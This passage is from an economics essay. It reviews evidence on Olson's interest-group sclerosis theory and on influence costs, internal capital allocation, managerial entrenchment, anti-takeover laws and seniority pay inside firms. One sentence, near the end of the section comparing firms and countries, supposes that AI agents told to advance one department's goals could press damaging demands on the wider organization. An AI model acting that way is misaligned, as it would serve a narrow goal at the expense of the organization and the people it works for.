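Wallis and Oates re-examined the question in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in with Age?* (1988), using data for the whole twentieth century. They found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have larger governments, whereas Olson's theory would suggest smaller ones. Only one version of their analysis supported Olson, and it assumed that sclerosis caused all population movement between states. State totals can't distinguish people who left Ohio for Arizona because unions had made Ohio's factories uncompetitive, which would fit the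 theory, from people who left because of the winters.

Olson's defenders can reply that sclerosis should work partly through migration, so removing all of migration's effect would be unfair to the theory. That is reasonable, but it leaves the test inconclusive.

Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups*, uses union membership in 48 states from 1975 to 2004 instead of state age. In the long run, stronger unions go with faster growth until they cover 15.8 percent of employees, and with slower growth after that. The full effect takes about eight years. If this is right, groups do some good before they do harm, as Unger and van Waarden also believe. But union membership leaves out doctors, farmers and trade associations. It was also falling across the country in those years, so the study is better evidence about the strength of groups than about their accumulation.

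### Counting groups across countries

In 2003, Dennis Coates and Jac Heckelman published a test of the theory on investment, and they later extended the work to growth with Bonnie Wilson. *Special-Interest Groups and Growth* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007) counted the interest groups in 86 countries at two points in time, which gave 169 observations. Countries with more groups had slower economic growth, capital accumulation and productivity growth. The link with productivity fits Olson's claim about new technology.

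A count of interest groups is better evidence than state age because it measures groups directly, but it gives a national farmers' federation the same weight as an association of piano tuners. This can be misleading, as in Britain, where the number of unions fell while membership per union rose twentyfold.

Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works in 2007 and concluded that the evidence generally, though not universally, supports Olson's theory. Of 28 statistical studies, 16 supported it, 5 had mixed results and 7 gave no support. Heckelman had written some of the studies he reviewed. He found no sign that the results depended on the method, the type of journal or where the researchers lived.

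A tally like this probably makes the support look firmer than it is. Many of the studies reuse the same states and the same rich countries over overlapping years, so they are far from 28 independent tests. More importantly, Heckelman notes that only a handful of studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate groups. Many others related stability to growth without directly testing that step. A finding that old states grow slowly fits Olson's theory, but it also fits catch-up growth.

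Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, used meta-regression, which treats each published result as a data point and tests whether features of the studies explain why they disagree. Hager concluded that the theory is too broad for such statistics to settle, and that a proper test would also have to examine each country's institutions. Hager's 2023 review of regressions and case studies, *Lobbying and Macroeconomic Development*, examines how researchers have quantified Olson's main concepts. Measurement is probably the right focus, because age, union membership and the number of groups each measure something different.

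### Why a state's age is a doubtful instrument

In *Estimating the Cost of Regulatory Accumulation* (April 2024), McLaughlin and Wong use Olson's theory as the starting point for estimating the cost of regulation. They counted restrictions in the administrative rules of 46 states by searching for five expressions, such as "shall" and "must", and found an average of about 255,000 per state.

Comparing regulation with growth directly would be unreliable because each can affect the other. For example, a state that expects a bad decade may cut its rules. Economists try to avoid this problem with an instrument, a third variable that affects regulation but has no other connection with growth. McLaughlin and Wong chose the age of the state, reasoning that older states have more interest groups and therefore more rules. They estimate that a state 50 years older has about 23 percent more restrictions.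 They conclude that a 10 percent increase in restrictions lowers personal income by 0.47 percent, or about a sixth of a typical year's growth.

The instrument's first problem is that it is weak, meaning that age predicts regulation only loosely. Economists usually want the F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, to be at least 10. The paper reports 2.9 for age and early population together, and its coefficients imply between 4 and 5 for age alone. McLaughlin and Wong acknowledge this and add a test that remains valid with weak instruments. The effect still appears in that test, but the 90 percent confidence interval is so wide that 10 percent more restrictions could reduce a state's income by anything from 0.14 percent to more than 5 percent.

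The other problem is more serious. The estimate assumes that a state's age affects growth only through regulation, but age could plausibly affect growth in other ways. Older states have older industries and colder winters, and people have been leaving them for generations. In Olson's own theory, unions and cartels slow growth even without written rules.

McLaughlin and Wong reply with a placebo test that replaces age with longitude or latitude as the instrument. If age stood for geography, these should work just as well, but neither gives a statistically significant result. However, the estimate using longitude is −0.048, almost the same as the −0.049 they get using age, and it misses significance because it is less precise. The test therefore does not rule out that a state's age mostly measures how far east it is.

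The paper's main result also covers a single year, 2021 to 2022, when pandemic aid was ending and government transfers per person fell by about 13 percent in the average state. Transfers fell further in the more heavily regulated states, which could account for part of the difference in income. The figure of 0.47 percent therefore deserves little weight, but the paper's finding that older states have more rules offers some support for Olson.

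Together, the tests make it plausible that narrow interest groups slow growth in some countries. The evidence that these groups build up steadily as a country ages is considerably weaker, and that part of the theory would matter most for an aging organization.

### From countries to firms

None of these studies examined the internal workings of a company. A company differs from a country in ways that weaken some steps of Olson's argument and strengthen others.

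Slow formation is the step in Olson's theory that changes most when the theory is applied to a firm. A department has a head, a budget and a weekly meeting from the day the firm creates it. Its head can assign someone to argue for more money and reward good work, so the department hardly has a free-rider problem. But if departments can make demands from the first day, the difficulty of organizing can't explain why a firm gets worse over 20 years. Some other process must take time. Informal alliances may form slowly across departments, for example among engineers who joined in the same decade, or the firm may keep adding departments and close few of them.

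The damage condition also applies within firms, where *s* may be smaller than in a country. Suppose the members of a department together own 0.5 percent of the firm's shares and otherwise draw fixed salaries. They gain from a change worth $100,000 to them as long as it costs the firm less than $20 million and the loss doesn't threaten their jobs. The same condition applies to the British factories with a union for every craft. If each craft earned 10 percent of the factory's income, its union could gain from demands that cost the factory up to ten times what they brought in. For a single union whose workers together earned 70 percent, the limit would be about 1.4 times.

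Unlike a country, however, a firm has a chief executive who can refuse a budget request, merge two departments or close one, whereas no voter can cancel a tariff. An executive who owns the whole firm bears the full loss from granting a wasteful request and so has a strong reason to refuse it. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, makes a similar point about rulers. A dictator who feels secure has an encompassing interest in the country's output and provides order and other public goods, while one who expects to lose power soon gains more by seizing existing wealth. Most chief executives fall somewhere between the two, because they own a small part of the firm and will leave within some years. Having only one person to persuade also makes lobbying easier, if that person has to rely on the departments for information.

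Owners also have a collective action problem. A shareholder with a thousandth of the shares who spends a month investigating waste gets only a thousandth of the savings. Selling the shares is much easier, so the shareholders with the best reason to complain often leave instead.

Firms also benefit from easy exit. Customers can go to a competitor, which limits what groups inside the firm can fight over, and a badly run firm can go bankrupt or be bought. Companies disappear far more often than countries suffer defeat or revolution. These pressures are probably weakest for old firms in established markets, which Loderer and Waelchli found were less likely to be taken over. And a merger or reorganization may not break up the groups inside a firm any more thoroughly than the war broke up German trade associations, since people who have worked together for years still know one another afterward.

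Olson assumes that people care much more about their own income, or their group's, than about the total. He also assumes that everyone in a group shares its gains, that most groups are a small part of the whole, that nobody is responsible for dissolving them, and that those who lose from these gains find the loss hard to see. If staff wanted only what was best for the whole organization, a transfer to their own group would have no value in itself, and the theory would predict no damage. Loyalty to the group, however, is enough to end free-riding within it. Staff who want nothing for themselves but work wholeheartedly for their department would organize faster than selfish staff and make the same damaging demands. AI agents instructed to advance one department's goals could be in the same position.

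## How units and employees lobby inside a firm

A department that wants more money has only one executive to persuade, unlike Olson's coalitions. Economists use the term "influence activities" for efforts to sway a superior's decision. These include padding a forecast, leaving bad news out of a report, and spending a morning finding out what is on next week's agenda.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory in a series of papers from 1988 onwards. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) distinguish two drawbacks of giving executives wide authority. The first is that executives may misuse it, out of favoritism, corruption or a feeling that managers are paid to manage. A company can reduce this risk by choosing honest and capable executives. The second is that staff will try to influence even an incorruptible boss, which creates what Milgrom and Roberts call influence costs. These include the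 working time spent on persuasion, the bad decisions caused by distorted information, and the losses from whatever the company does to prevent both.

A boss who knows that staff are slanting their reports can't always correct for it. When the US Congress sets military budgets, for example, it depends on the armed services for information. It knows that rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for national security all influence their requests, but it can't tell how much each influences any particular request.

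### A model of lobbying

Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, derives a simple formula for the amount of lobbying:

*L = N · c · g · w*

Here *N* is the number of decisions that someone else makes for the manager, and *c* is how much the manager cares about them. *g* is the difference between what the manager wants and what the decision-maker would choose with the same facts, and *w* is the weight that the decision-maker gives to evidence the manager can shape.

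A hypothetical claims department needs 20 people in an average year, with a standard deviation of 4. Even an honest yearly workload report has an error with a standard deviation of 4, so the executive takes the midpoint between the reported number and the long-run average of 20. An honest report of 28 would get the department 24 people. The department's head always wants 4 more people than the work requires.

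If the staffing is wrong by *x* people, the company loses *x²/2* times $10,000. Padding the report by *L* people uses up staff time worth *L²/2* times $10,000. This cost rises faster than the padding because the first hours are taken from unimportant work and later hours from important work. With *c* equal to 1, the head pads the report by 1 × 1 × 4 × ½, or 2 people, at a cost of $20,000.

The padding doesn't get the department more staff, since the executive expects it and subtracts 2 from the reported figure. But the head can't safely stop, because the executive would also subtract 2 from an honest report and leave the department one person short.

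| Situation | Padding | Lobbying cost | Cost of staffing errors | Total | Total if staff is fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Head cares twice as much | 4 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Head wants 8 extra people | 4 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Report settles three such decisions | 6 | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 |

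In the basic case, the company does better by listening to the department than by fixing its staff at 20. Fixing the number works better when the department head cares more about staffing or wants more staff, even though the number is often wrong. It also works better when the executive uses the same report to set two other budgets that matter as much as staffing, because the report is then worth three times as much to the company but the loss from lobbying is nine times as large.

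### Why a firm may choose rigid rules

Instead of following a rigid rule, the executive could listen to the department but discount its report, though this works only if the executive can commit to the discount in advance. In the basic case, the executive would do best to give the report a weight of one third instead of one half. The head would then pad it by only 1.3 people, and the total cost would fall from $60,000 to about $53,000. But by the time the report arrives, the head has already spent the time padding it, and the executive makes a better decision by giving it a weight of one half. The head foresees this and pads the report by 2 people.

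Milgrom and Roberts give promotions as an example. A company might like to motivate its staff by promising to promote whoever does the current job best. But when a higher post opens, it will want the candidate best qualified for that post. Staff know this, so they put effort into improving their credentials that would otherwise go into their work.

A firm can prevent lobbying over a decision by settling it with a rule that the executive can't easily set aside. Promotion by seniority sometimes puts the wrong person in a job, but nobody can win the job by lobbying for it. Such rules make the most sense for decisions that matter a lot to staff but little to the company, such as who gets which office.

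Flat pay reduces lobbying by lowering the stake, *c*. Employees have less reason to lobby for a promotion that brings only a small raise. Milgrom and Roberts believed that large Japanese firms of the time combined small pay differences, promotion by seniority and lifetime employment for this reason, and that the combination let the firms involve employees widely in decisions without inviting much lobbying. A university limits lobbying in another way when it makes each school live on its own revenue. The schools can still complain that others are better off, but the central administration has less to give them.

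All of these defenses have drawbacks. The company promotes less able people, good employees leave for better pay, and useful information never reaches the people who need it. These effects look like ordinary bureaucratic decay to an outsider.

Powell uses this argument to question Bloom and Van Reenen's finding that firms with better management practices perform better. If firms with complicated decisions are more exposed to lobbying, they will choose rigid practices and also perform worse, but the rigidity will not be the cause. Copying a more successful firm's flexible practices would then harm them. This is a useful warning against judging rules by the performance of the firms that have them, but it assumes that firms choose their practices well, when a firm may have a rule only because nobody removed it.

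### Why lobbying may grow with age

None of these models includes the firm's age, so they imply more lobbying in older firms only if something in the formula tends to rise with age.

Lobbying may increase with the number of decisions that head office makes for its units. Powell shows that bringing decisions under one manager increases the total cost of lobbying. Using the numbers from the basic case, suppose two managers each control one decision and care about both. Each pads the evidence for the other's decision by 2, at a total cost of $40,000. If one of them controls both decisions, the other pads by 4, which costs $80,000. After IBM reduced the independence of its personal computer division in 1984, the division's head regularly spent several days a week at headquarters dealing with internal politics and seeking approvals.

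Acquisitions also bring more decisions to head office. In late 1980 Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers and 25 percent of its explorationists. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, and a Tenneco executive said the company had to pay everyone by the same standard. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco wanted pay like Houston's, though they acknowledge that executives may have seen a chance to cut wages. Only the first explanation involves lobbying, so the case is weak evidence for the theory.

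Lobbying may also increase when a company's growth slows, because the stakes rise. A fast-growing company can give every division more people, but in a shrinking one some divisions have to lose them. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argue that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates influence costs in multi-unit companies, and that these costs would be smaller or absent in single-focus companies. A failing division has a strong incentive to ask head office to cover its losses, because the money lets it put off becoming efficient. This helps explain why companies sell such divisions.

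However, selling off a division can also provoke lobbying. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model a division manager who harms the company by acting to make a sale less likely.

Age could also reduce lobbying. An executive who has watched a department for 20 years may know its workload well enough to give its reports little weight, and in Powell's formula a lower *w* means less padding. So the theory predicts more lobbying in old firms that have become complicated or stopped growing, rather than in old firms generally. Direct evidence is scarce, but de Figueiredo, Rawley and Rider conclude in *Why Are Firms Rigid?* that internal politics alone may be enough to reduce the number of new products firms introduce, even in a highly innovative industry.

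### Divisions competing for capital

The investment budget is usually the largest sum that divisions can lobby for. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, division managers can spend time improving their bargaining position, for example by looking for other jobs, and the chief executive has to offer them something to stay. An owner would pay them in cash, but a chief executive who answers to outside investors may prefer to give them a bigger investment budget, because that money belongs to the investors. Managers of weak divisions give up less by neglecting their work, so they bargain harder and their divisions get too much capital.

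Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, reach a similar result while assuming that head office wants only to maximize the company's value. Each division head can choose the most productive investment, whose returns other divisions will partly share, or a less productive one whose returns are easier for the division to keep. When one division has much better prospects than another, its head expects to give away more than the division gets back, and so chooses the less productive investment. Head office can prevent this by moving capital to the weaker division to make the two more equal. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales also found that diversified American firms with greater differences between divisions tended to invest more in divisions with poor prospects and to have lower value between 1980 and 1993.

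For a time, stock prices seemed to confirm that something was wrong with diversified companies. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, valued each part of a company as if it were a separate firm and found that diversified companies were worth 13 to 15 percent less than the sum of their parts.

Later research undermined much of this evidence. *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, 2002) showed that companies often diversify by buying businesses that were already cheap, which lowers the companies' value relative to the benchmark without destroying any value. *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (Villalonga, 2004) used census data on individual workplaces instead of the segments that companies define for their own accounts, and found a premium rather than a discount.

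Measuring a division's prospects is just as difficult. A division has no share price and therefore no Tobin's q, so researchers usually use the typical q of independent firms in its industry. Whited (2001), in *Is It Inefficient Investment that Causes the Diversification Discount?*, corrected for the error this introduces and found no remaining evidence that companies misallocate capital. Chevalier (2004), in *What Do We Know About Cross-Subsidization?*, looked at pairs of firms that later merged and found the supposed signs of cross-subsidy in their investments before the merger, when neither could have been subsidizing the other.

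The best evidence for lobbying comes from a single company. Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, obtained data on a multinational conglomerate's planned and actual allocations to its business units. When the company had a cash windfall, units with more powerful managers received more of it and then performed worse. Data from one company can't show how common this is, but they avoid the measurement problems that weaken the larger studies. Internal power probably distorts some investment decisions, but the claim that it makes diversified companies in general worth less remains unproven.

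### How past rewards lock in power

An executive who can't pay for good advice in cash can promise a subordinate more say in future decisions. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) shows how a series of such promises, though sensible, can leave a company with the wrong people in charge.

In their model, a subordinate recommends a project every year and the executive accepts or rejects it. Say that the subordinate's favorite project is worth 3 to the subordinate and 2 to the company. The company's best project is worth 3 to the company and 2 to the subordinate, but it exists in only half of all years, and only the subordinate knows when. A default project is worth nothing to either. The model allows four arrangements:

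| Arrangement | What the subordinate recommends | Company's average per year | Subordinate's average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Company's best project if it exists, otherwise the favorite | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Full power | Always the favorite | 2 | 3 |
| Restricted power | Company's best project if it exists, otherwise the default | 1.5 | 1 |
| No power | Always the default | 0 | 0 |

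Cooperation is best for the company, but the subordinate can gain 1 by hiding the company's best project and recommending their own favorite. The executive can't tell this apart from a year in which the subordinate was honest and the best project didn't exist.

The executive therefore has to make the subordinate's future depend on each recommendation, promising more power later whenever the subordinate recommends the company's project and less whenever the subordinate recommends the favorite. A subordinate who values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's will give up a benefit of 1 now only if prospects from next year on improve by at least 1.11.

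An executive does best to delay both rewards and punishments for as long as possible. A subordinate who can still lose a reward or avoid a punishment has a reason to make good recommendations, and neither incentive costs the company anything while it is pending.

But the most the executive can promise is full power forever. Once the subordinate has recommended the company's project enough times, the executive can keep the promise only by handing over full power permanently. If the subordinate instead recommends the favorite enough times, the executive has to restrict the subordinate's power permanently. Li and colleagues prove that cooperation always ends after a finite time. With the numbers above, the company's average then falls from 2.5 a year to either 2 or 1.5.

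Luck in the early years decides which of these happens, since even an honest subordinate can go several years without a company project to recommend. Two companies that start out identical can therefore end up with different structures and profits. The less successful one can't simply copy the other, because its staff would see that as a broken promise.

In the model, if the executive takes back a subordinate's power, the subordinate stops cooperating altogether. The company then earns nothing, compared with 2 if the executive leaves the subordinate in charge.

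Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017), a summary from the business school where two of the researchers worked, describes the subordinate as ending up with either full discretion or none. The proofs also allow for restricted power, in which the company still uses some of what the subordinate knows. With the numbers above, the subordinate never loses all power.

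The model can also explain why a company fails to act on an opportunity that everybody can see. Li and colleagues add a new project that would benefit the company more than any other and that the executive can observe directly. The company would adopt it immediately if it were available at the start, but may delay it or never adopt it if it appears after the subordinate has earned enough power, because adopting it would break the earlier promise. They apply this to Sears, which kept its mail-order catalog into the early 1990s although analysts had argued for years that the money would be better spent on its stores. The catalog had once brought in a huge share of Sears's revenue, and its managers had gained power as a result.

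Sears's executives may also have misjudged the catalog's prospects, or its managers may have lobbied well. Li, Matouschek and Powell say in *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), an earlier draft of the paper, that they know of no empirical study of how control within firms changes over time. The theory thus rests on its logic and a few business histories.

It also depends on some strong assumptions. The draft shows that cooperation could last indefinitely if the executive could see which projects were available, or if money could flow freely in both directions, so that the subordinate in effect paid for the right to choose. Bonuses alone would not prevent the decline. The draft also assumes that the same executive stays forever, but a new one may not feel bound by a predecessor's promises. Unless successors usually keep such promises, they are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the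 decline that Loderer and Waelchli found even under fairly new chief executives.

The lobbying formula's essential assumption about motives is that a manager wants something different from what the executive would choose with the same facts. Powell attributes this difference to private benefits such as career prospects, but loyalty to the claims department would lead its head to pad the report just as much. The power model likewise requires only that the subordinate prefer one project to another. Scharfstein and Stein's model depends more on self-interest, because its managers bargain for better terms and its chief executive prefers to spend investors' money. The structural assumptions are that subordinates hold the information and that superiors have discretion they can't credibly give up. If everyone wanted only what was best for the company and agreed on what that was, the lobbying would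 stop. The company would still lose $40,000 a year to staffing errors, because even honest reports from the claims department are imprecise. Any rules the company had adopted against lobbying would also remain until someone repealed them.

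## How managers and long-serving staff protect their positions

A superior who is tired of padded budget requests can replace the person who sends them, but managers and staff have ways of making themselves hard to replace. Economists call this entrenchment, a term that also covers any rule that makes an incumbent hard to remove. Some of what looks like entrenchment among long-serving employees, though, is the later part of a fair exchange with their employer.

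### Investments that suit the manager

A secretary can become hard to replace by keeping files in an order that nobody else understands. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argue that chief executives do much the same by investing shareholders' money in businesses that need their particular skills. An executive who is good at running railroads may use spare cash to expand the railroad, even though shareholders might do better if it were paid out as dividends. The larger railroad makes the executive's skill worth more to shareholders, who can't recover the money already spent on tunnels, so the executive becomes harder to replace.

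In the model, a project of size *I* earns *a · B(I)* under the incumbent and *b · B(I)* under the best available replacement, with *a* greater than *b*. By the time the board discusses pay, the firm has already spent the money. The board therefore looks only at the gap between the two managers, *(a − b) · B(I)*, and the incumbent can bargain for a fraction *k* of it. An incumbent who owns a share *θ* of the firm chooses *I* so that

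*θ · [a · B′(I) − 1] + (1 − θ) · k · (a − b) · B′(I) = 0*

The first term is the executive's loss, as a shareholder, from spending too much, and the second is the gain in pay. Suppose *B(I)* is the square root of *I* in millions of dollars, *a* is 10, *b* is 8, and the executive can win a tenth of the gap.

| Executive's share of the firm | Spending on the railroad | Value to the firm after spending | Executive's pay |
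|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the firm | $25.0 million | $25.0 million | $1.00 million |
| 10% | $34.8 million | $24.2 million | $1.18 million |
| 5% | $47.6 million | $21.4 million | $1.38 million |
| 2% | $98.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.98 million |

An executive with a 5 percent stake costs the firm $3.6 million to gain $380,000 in extra pay. In the last row, the project is worth almost nothing, and a real board or a hostile bidder would probably have stepped in before then.

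Spending makes a manager harder to replace only if a successor can't undo it. Hiring extra workers does little, because the next manager can fire them. Personal promises work better, because employees who were promised a promotion by the chief executive may leave when the chief executive does. Shleifer and Vishny mention Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Such loyalties could also explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing that executive would have been a mistake. A fired executive can take customers to a rival, but many customers stay after an executive dies, and the firm no longer has to pay for the executive's hold over them.

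Executives who are doing badly have a different reason to spend, which is to become useful again. For example, an executive with a marketing background whose business would be better run by a cost-cutter can buy a company with famous brands. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which firms with poor prospects lost market value when they announced a takeover bid. These findings fit their theory, but they would also be expected if executives simply enjoyed buying companies. Shleifer and Vishny admit that this second explanation would be extremely difficult to reject, because it could account for anything managers do by saying that they like doing it.

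### Spare cash in mature firms

Mature firms often have the most money for such projects. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth its cost. A fast-growing firm has none and must keep asking investors for money, which gives them regular chances to examine its plans. A firm with profitable old products and few new ideas can keep spending for years without asking investors for more.

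Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with too many refineries and too much oil in reserve, but it was still very profitable. The ten largest oil companies had combined cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring for oil, although the estimates Jensen cites put the return on each dollar spent at between less than 60 cents and 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought the office-equipment maker Vydec. Jensen grants that some of these purchases failed through bad luck.

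Managers resist shrinking a firm because their power and pay tend to grow with its size, and because cancelling projects threatens the careers of everyone who works on them. Jensen also mentions that many firms reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, and so need growth to create a steady supply of new senior posts.

It is less obvious why a chief executive with a generous severance deal would resist closing redundant plants. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* points out that such an executive might end up richer by closing them, and should be in demand at other declining companies. One possible explanation is that the executive's skills are worth much less elsewhere, which is also why Shleifer and Vishny's railroad manager stays with railroads.

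Jensen's remedy was debt, because a firm can cut its dividend, but its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it misses an interest payment. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. All three bought back a quarter to a half of their shares and cut spending, and their shareholders gained 20 to 35 percent of the companies' market value.

Oil in the early 1980s was an extreme case, because the industry had a windfall just when it needed to shrink. Loderer and colleagues' cash figures suggest that older firms in general don't hoard money. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a reassessment of Jensen's argument, firms at the stage of life when they distribute cash account for most of the value and earnings of public stock markets. The temptation Jensen described may be widespread, but most mature firms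 that face it evidently pay out a good deal of their money.

### The quiet-life study

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studies what managers do with the extra freedom when they feel safer in their jobs, using the business combination laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. These laws make a hostile buyer wait three to five years before merging with the target or selling its assets, unless the target's board agreed beforehand. Many buyers in the 1980s paid for takeovers by selling parts of the target, so the delay made hostile bids hard to finance.

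A state anti-takeover law covers firms incorporated in that state, wherever their factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan give the example of two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware-incorporated firm and the other by a California-incorporated firm. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first firm gained protection, although both plants faced the same local economy. The difference between the changes at the two plants is an estimate of the law's effect. The study used about 224,000 yearly observations of manufacturing plants between 1976 and 1995.

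| Outcome | Change after a law | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay of production workers | +1.3% | |
| Pay in head offices and other support offices | about +4% | |
| Plants closed or sold each year | −2.5 points | 9% |
| Plants opened or bought each year | −1.9 points | 6.5% |
| Productivity rank within the industry | −1.3 percentiles | |
| Return on capital | −0.8 points | 21% |
| Firm's total plants, capital, staff or output | no clear change | |

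Managers whose jobs became safer opened fewer plants, whereas empire-builders would be expected to open more. They also closed fewer, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager would rather avoid hard decisions. Closing a plant means layoffs and perhaps a fight with a union, while opening one means learning something new. Managers may have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with workers. The only sign of empire-building was in head offices and similar support offices, where the number of employees rose by roughly 9 to 12 percent, an estimate based on only four years of data.

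Managers may also close few plants because they are bad at it. *Management and Firm Dynamism* shows that better-managed firms buy, sell, open and close more plants. Bertrand and Mullainathan compare each firm with itself before and after a law protected it from takeover, so lasting differences in ability can't explain their result. But the protection could have kept weak managers in jobs they would otherwise have lost, making firms less active even if no good manager chose to relax.

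Some of the study's own checks also raise doubts about its findings. The estimated fall in return on capital shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2 when the analysis allows for large and small plants having different good and bad years. Plant openings were also 1.7 points higher than usual in the year before a law passed, which the law can't easily have caused.

### Did the laws protect anyone?

Legal scholars doubt that state anti-takeover laws made much difference to managers. By the time most states passed them, boards already had a stronger defense, the poison pill. It gives every shareholder except the hostile bidder a right to new shares, which dilutes the bidder's stake and makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. Delaware's highest court approved the pill in 1985. Because a board can adopt one within a day, before any bid could go through, lawyers say that even a firm without a pill has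 a "shadow pill."

If the critics are right, the effects are suspiciously large. Closures fell by more than a quarter of their usual rate, which is a lot for a law that gave most boards little they didn't already have.

Catan and Kahan (2016), in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes*, also found that Bertrand and Mullainathan's method misclassified many firms. Of the 331 firms it classed as never protected in their comparison sample, 152 were incorporated in states that had passed a business combination law or a law approving poison pills. By the start of 1988, the method classed 18.5 percent of firms as protected, against 64 percent by Catan and Kahan's count. Ownership was a further problem, because in 30 percent of the firms with ownership data, directors and executives held at least 30 percent of the shares, which made a hostile takeover difficult with or without a law.

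Another problem is that an earlier generation of state laws gave firms strong protection until the Supreme Court struck such laws down in 1982, as Karpoff and Wittry (2018) point out in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*. In their data, about 90 percent of the firms later covered by business combination laws had been under one of these older laws, so a study that treats the years from 1976 to 1982 as unprotected gets those years wrong. Bertrand and Mullainathan got similar results from 1987 to 1995 alone, which weakens this objection to their study, but the shadow pill matters most in those years.

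Economists later recognized a flaw in the statistical method. The laws came in at different times, so firms that were already protected served as the comparison for firms that gained protection afterwards. Suppose a law lowers a firm's profit by one point in its first year, two in its second, three in its third, and so on. In 1990, a newly covered firm loses one point, and a firm covered since 1986 loses one more point than it did in 1989. Comparing the two changes shows no effect, although the law is hurting both firms. If the loss grew by more than one point a year after the first year, the law would appear to help.

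Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, repeated the standard tests with methods that avoid this. For business combination laws, most estimates for seven company-level measures, including return on assets and debt, were close to zero or followed trends that had begun before the law. Baker did not test wages or plant openings and closures, so the central quiet-life findings have not been re-examined in the same way. The new estimates are also imprecise. For laws approving the poison pill, one 95 percent interval for the effect on return on assets runs from −4.4 to +1.1 percentage points, which easily includes a fall as large as the one Bertrand and Mullainathan reported for return on capital.

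Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 papers that used the business combination laws to study various outcomes, and with that many attempts some will find an effect by chance. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in two heavily used natural experiments, including these laws, and many of the published results no longer held up. The correction weakens the later papers more than it weakens an early one.

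The criticism also weakens the evidence against entrenchment that Loderer and colleagues drew from these laws. If the laws barely changed how safe managers were, the slower decline in value under them is little evidence for or against entrenchment.

Protection may also affect firms differently. Fich, Harford and Yore propose that in many firms it does more good than harm, because it makes the firm a more dependable partner and so encourages customers and suppliers to invest in working with it. They found signs of harm in firms prone to the quiet life. However, their study uses the same laws, along with the pill laws, so many of the same doubts apply. It remains plausible that managers like a quiet life, but the best-known evidence for this is weak on what caused the changes.

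### Pay that rises with seniority

Long-serving employees often earn more than newcomers who do the same job equally well. The extra pay looks like a rent, since many of them would stay for less. Edward Lazear showed in *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) that it can also be part of a bargain that benefits both employer and employee.

Imagine an employee who produces $60,000 a year when working hard and $50,000 when not, and whose boss can only occasionally tell the difference. If the firm pays $60,000 every year, being caught costs the employee little, because another firm would pay about the same. So the firm pays less than the work is worth at first and more later on. Ignoring interest, a 40-year career might look like this:

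| Years of service | Yearly output | Yearly pay | Owed to the employee at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | $60,000 | $45,000 | $150,000 |
| 11–20 | $60,000 | $55,000 | $200,000 |
| 21–30 | $60,000 | $65,000 | $150,000 |
| 31–40 | $60,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

Over the whole career the employee earns $2.4 million, exactly what the work was worth, because the high pay in the last decade makes up for being underpaid when young. Someone fired for slacking after 20 years loses $200,000 of deferred pay, so employees have a reason to keep working hard. Without deferred pay, the firm would get $50,000 of work a year and could pay no more than that.

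Lazear explained mandatory retirement as the end date that this bargain needs. The employee may well prefer to stay on at $75,000 a year after year 40, but by then the firm has repaid everything it owed. Each further year costs the firm $15,000 more than it gets from the employee's work, and that excess is a rent. The United States abolished mandatory retirement for most jobs in 1986, which made some of these bargains more expensive than the firms had agreed to.

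The firm can also cheat, by breaking its promise of higher pay later. After 20 years it has underpaid each employee by a total of $200,000, and it could save money by replacing them all. It has a reason to keep its word if it still wants to hire young people on the same terms. Once it stops hiring, it has less to lose, so older staff have more reason to want the promise in a contract, or to rely on a particular chief executive to honor it. Deferred pay can therefore help entrench the chief executive too.

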